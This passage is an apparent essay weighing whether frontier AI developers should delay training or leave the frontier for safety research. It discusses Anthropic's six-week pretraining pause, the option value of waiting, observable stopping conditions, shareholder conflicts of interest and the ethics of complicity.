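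It's hard to say how much of the signal remains when a developer gives up less. In the studies of climate researchers, partial reform restored nearly as much credibility as complete reform, but in Quek's experiment a small sacrifice was no better than none. Anthropic's six-week delay looks more like a small sacrifice, since investors reacted calmly and smaller-scale research is continuing, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026).

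A longer delay would be a stronger signal and allow more safety work. In Gan's scenario, a developer that puts all its computing power into safety research halves the monthly danger from later models every 2.9 months. Six weeks of this would cut the danger by about 28%, and seven and a half months by about 83%. Anthropic is doing far less than that because it still has customers to serve. Gan also assumes the rival needs about a year to catch up, a figure meant to describe one country's lead over another. An American company that waited seven and a half months would probably lose its lead to another American company long before the wait ended.

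A company that leaves the frontier for safety research keeps its staff together and avoids most of the suspicion that it has failed. Anthropic's delay has already shown on a small scale that staff can make this move. Mathur reports that many of the people Anthropic transferred to safety and security work came from the teams that train and run its models. The main difficulty is still getting access to newer models.

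A company gives up the least now by promising to stop at a later date, because it keeps its influence until then. It could say, for example, that it will stop training larger models on 1 January 2028 unless a regulator has the power to block dangerous training runs by then. This would give legislators a deadline. Anthropic's abandoned pause pledge is a good reason to doubt such promises, so the company should also put up money that it would lose by breaking its promise.

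### The value of waiting

Closing is hard to reverse, so a company that might soon learn something important has a reason to wait. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value. Suppose a company thinks it equally likely that closing has a 20% or a 2% chance of triggering restraint, and that it will know which in a year. The other numbers are those of the first example. If it closes now, the average chance is 11%, and the expected reduction in risk is

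0.2 + 1.1 − 1 = 0.3 points.

If the developer waits a year, it can choose to close only if the chance turns out to be 20%, in which case closing would reduce the risk by 0.2 + 2 − 1 = 1.2 points. There is a 50% chance of that, so waiting is worth 0.6 points, minus whatever is lost by waiting.

Waiting a year to abstain might do a lot of harm, because the company would spend that year helping to build more dangerous models and any restraint would come a year later. Safety research may become more productive as models improve, but Gan points out that later research does nothing about dangers that have already arisen.

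Waiting also works only if the company acts on what it learns. If there is a 50% chance that it would close when it should, waiting is worth 0.3 points, the same as closing now, even if the year's delay does no harm. The chance may well be lower for a company that has just sold shares to the public. It can always say that the next model will make safety research easier, or that a law is close.

The company could also learn more from a trial than from waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economic model of firms adopting AI, compares waiting, running a pilot and deploying fully. Faster progress can make waiting more attractive than deploying at once, but a pilot is valuable when it teaches the firm something it can use later. For a frontier developer, a long delay would be a kind of pilot, because it would show how rivals and governments react before the company does anything permanent.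 The comparison is imperfect because a firm that puts off buying software doesn't endanger anyone.

### Conditions for stopping

A company can best guard against endless waiting by saying in advance what would make it stop. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said on 30 November that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same. OpenAI proposed setting thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold.

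Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

Anthropic's conditions are no clearer. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Outsiders can't tell from this whether Anthropic will have met that standard in January.

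A useful condition names an event that outsiders can observe, a deadline, someone to judge and a consequence. For example, a company could promise to stop training larger models if its embedded evaluators reported that the company could no longer monitor its models reliably and it had not fixed this within 90 days. The company should also say what would show that staying at the frontier had failed. If it stays mainly because rivals copy its safeguards, it could name two or three that they must have adopted by the end of 2027, and leave the frontier if they haven't.

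Karnofsky would object that no one can draw such lines in advance, because so much depends on the political situation at the time. That is a fair objection to an automatic rule, but the company could instead make stopping the default and let an independent panel overrule it, provided the panel published its reasons. Critics would then know what had changed and could dispute those reasons.

Whoever judges whether a company should drop out of the AI race should own no shares in it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, notes that the leaders with the most say over dropping out also hold an outsized share of the equity. In the comments on the essay, an Anthropic employee said he wasn't sure he had ever thought about his shares when arguing for something that would cost the company money. A reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them.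 That seems right, especially for a decision that could wipe out most of someone's wealth.

### Why complicity is not another term

Adding complicity to the inequality as the equivalent of, say, half a point of risk would misrepresent the objection. A person who thinks it is wrong to help build something that may kill everyone does not think it becomes acceptable once the company's influence is worth 1.6 points instead of 1.5. Her objection limits which options she may choose from, and the inequality only compares the ones that remain. The limit need not be absolute, since she might think that a large enough reduction in risk would justify taking part, much as Williams did in Jim's case.

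Carlsmith asks separately whether a person's work at an AI company does more good than harm and whether, if so, it is also permissible. He thinks the answer to both questions is yes for some safety researchers, but says he is relying partly on intuition for the second.

Many people will be unsure whether the objection from complicity is sound. Weighting it by their confidence in it would require a way to compare wrongdoing with percentage points of risk, and nobody has a good one. Some cases can still be decided without it. If the estimated effects favour leaving, so does the objection. If they favour staying only by a small margin that depends on guesses about influence, the chance that the work is seriously wrong should be enough to justify leaving.

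The choice is hardest when staying at the frontier seems to reduce the risk by a lot. A company should then look for an option that keeps most of the benefit but does much less wrong, such as leaving the frontier for safety research. An individual engineer usually has an easier choice, because her employer's influence hardly depends on her and she can do safety work somewhere else. If she is unsure whether building these models is wrong, she gives up little by leaving.
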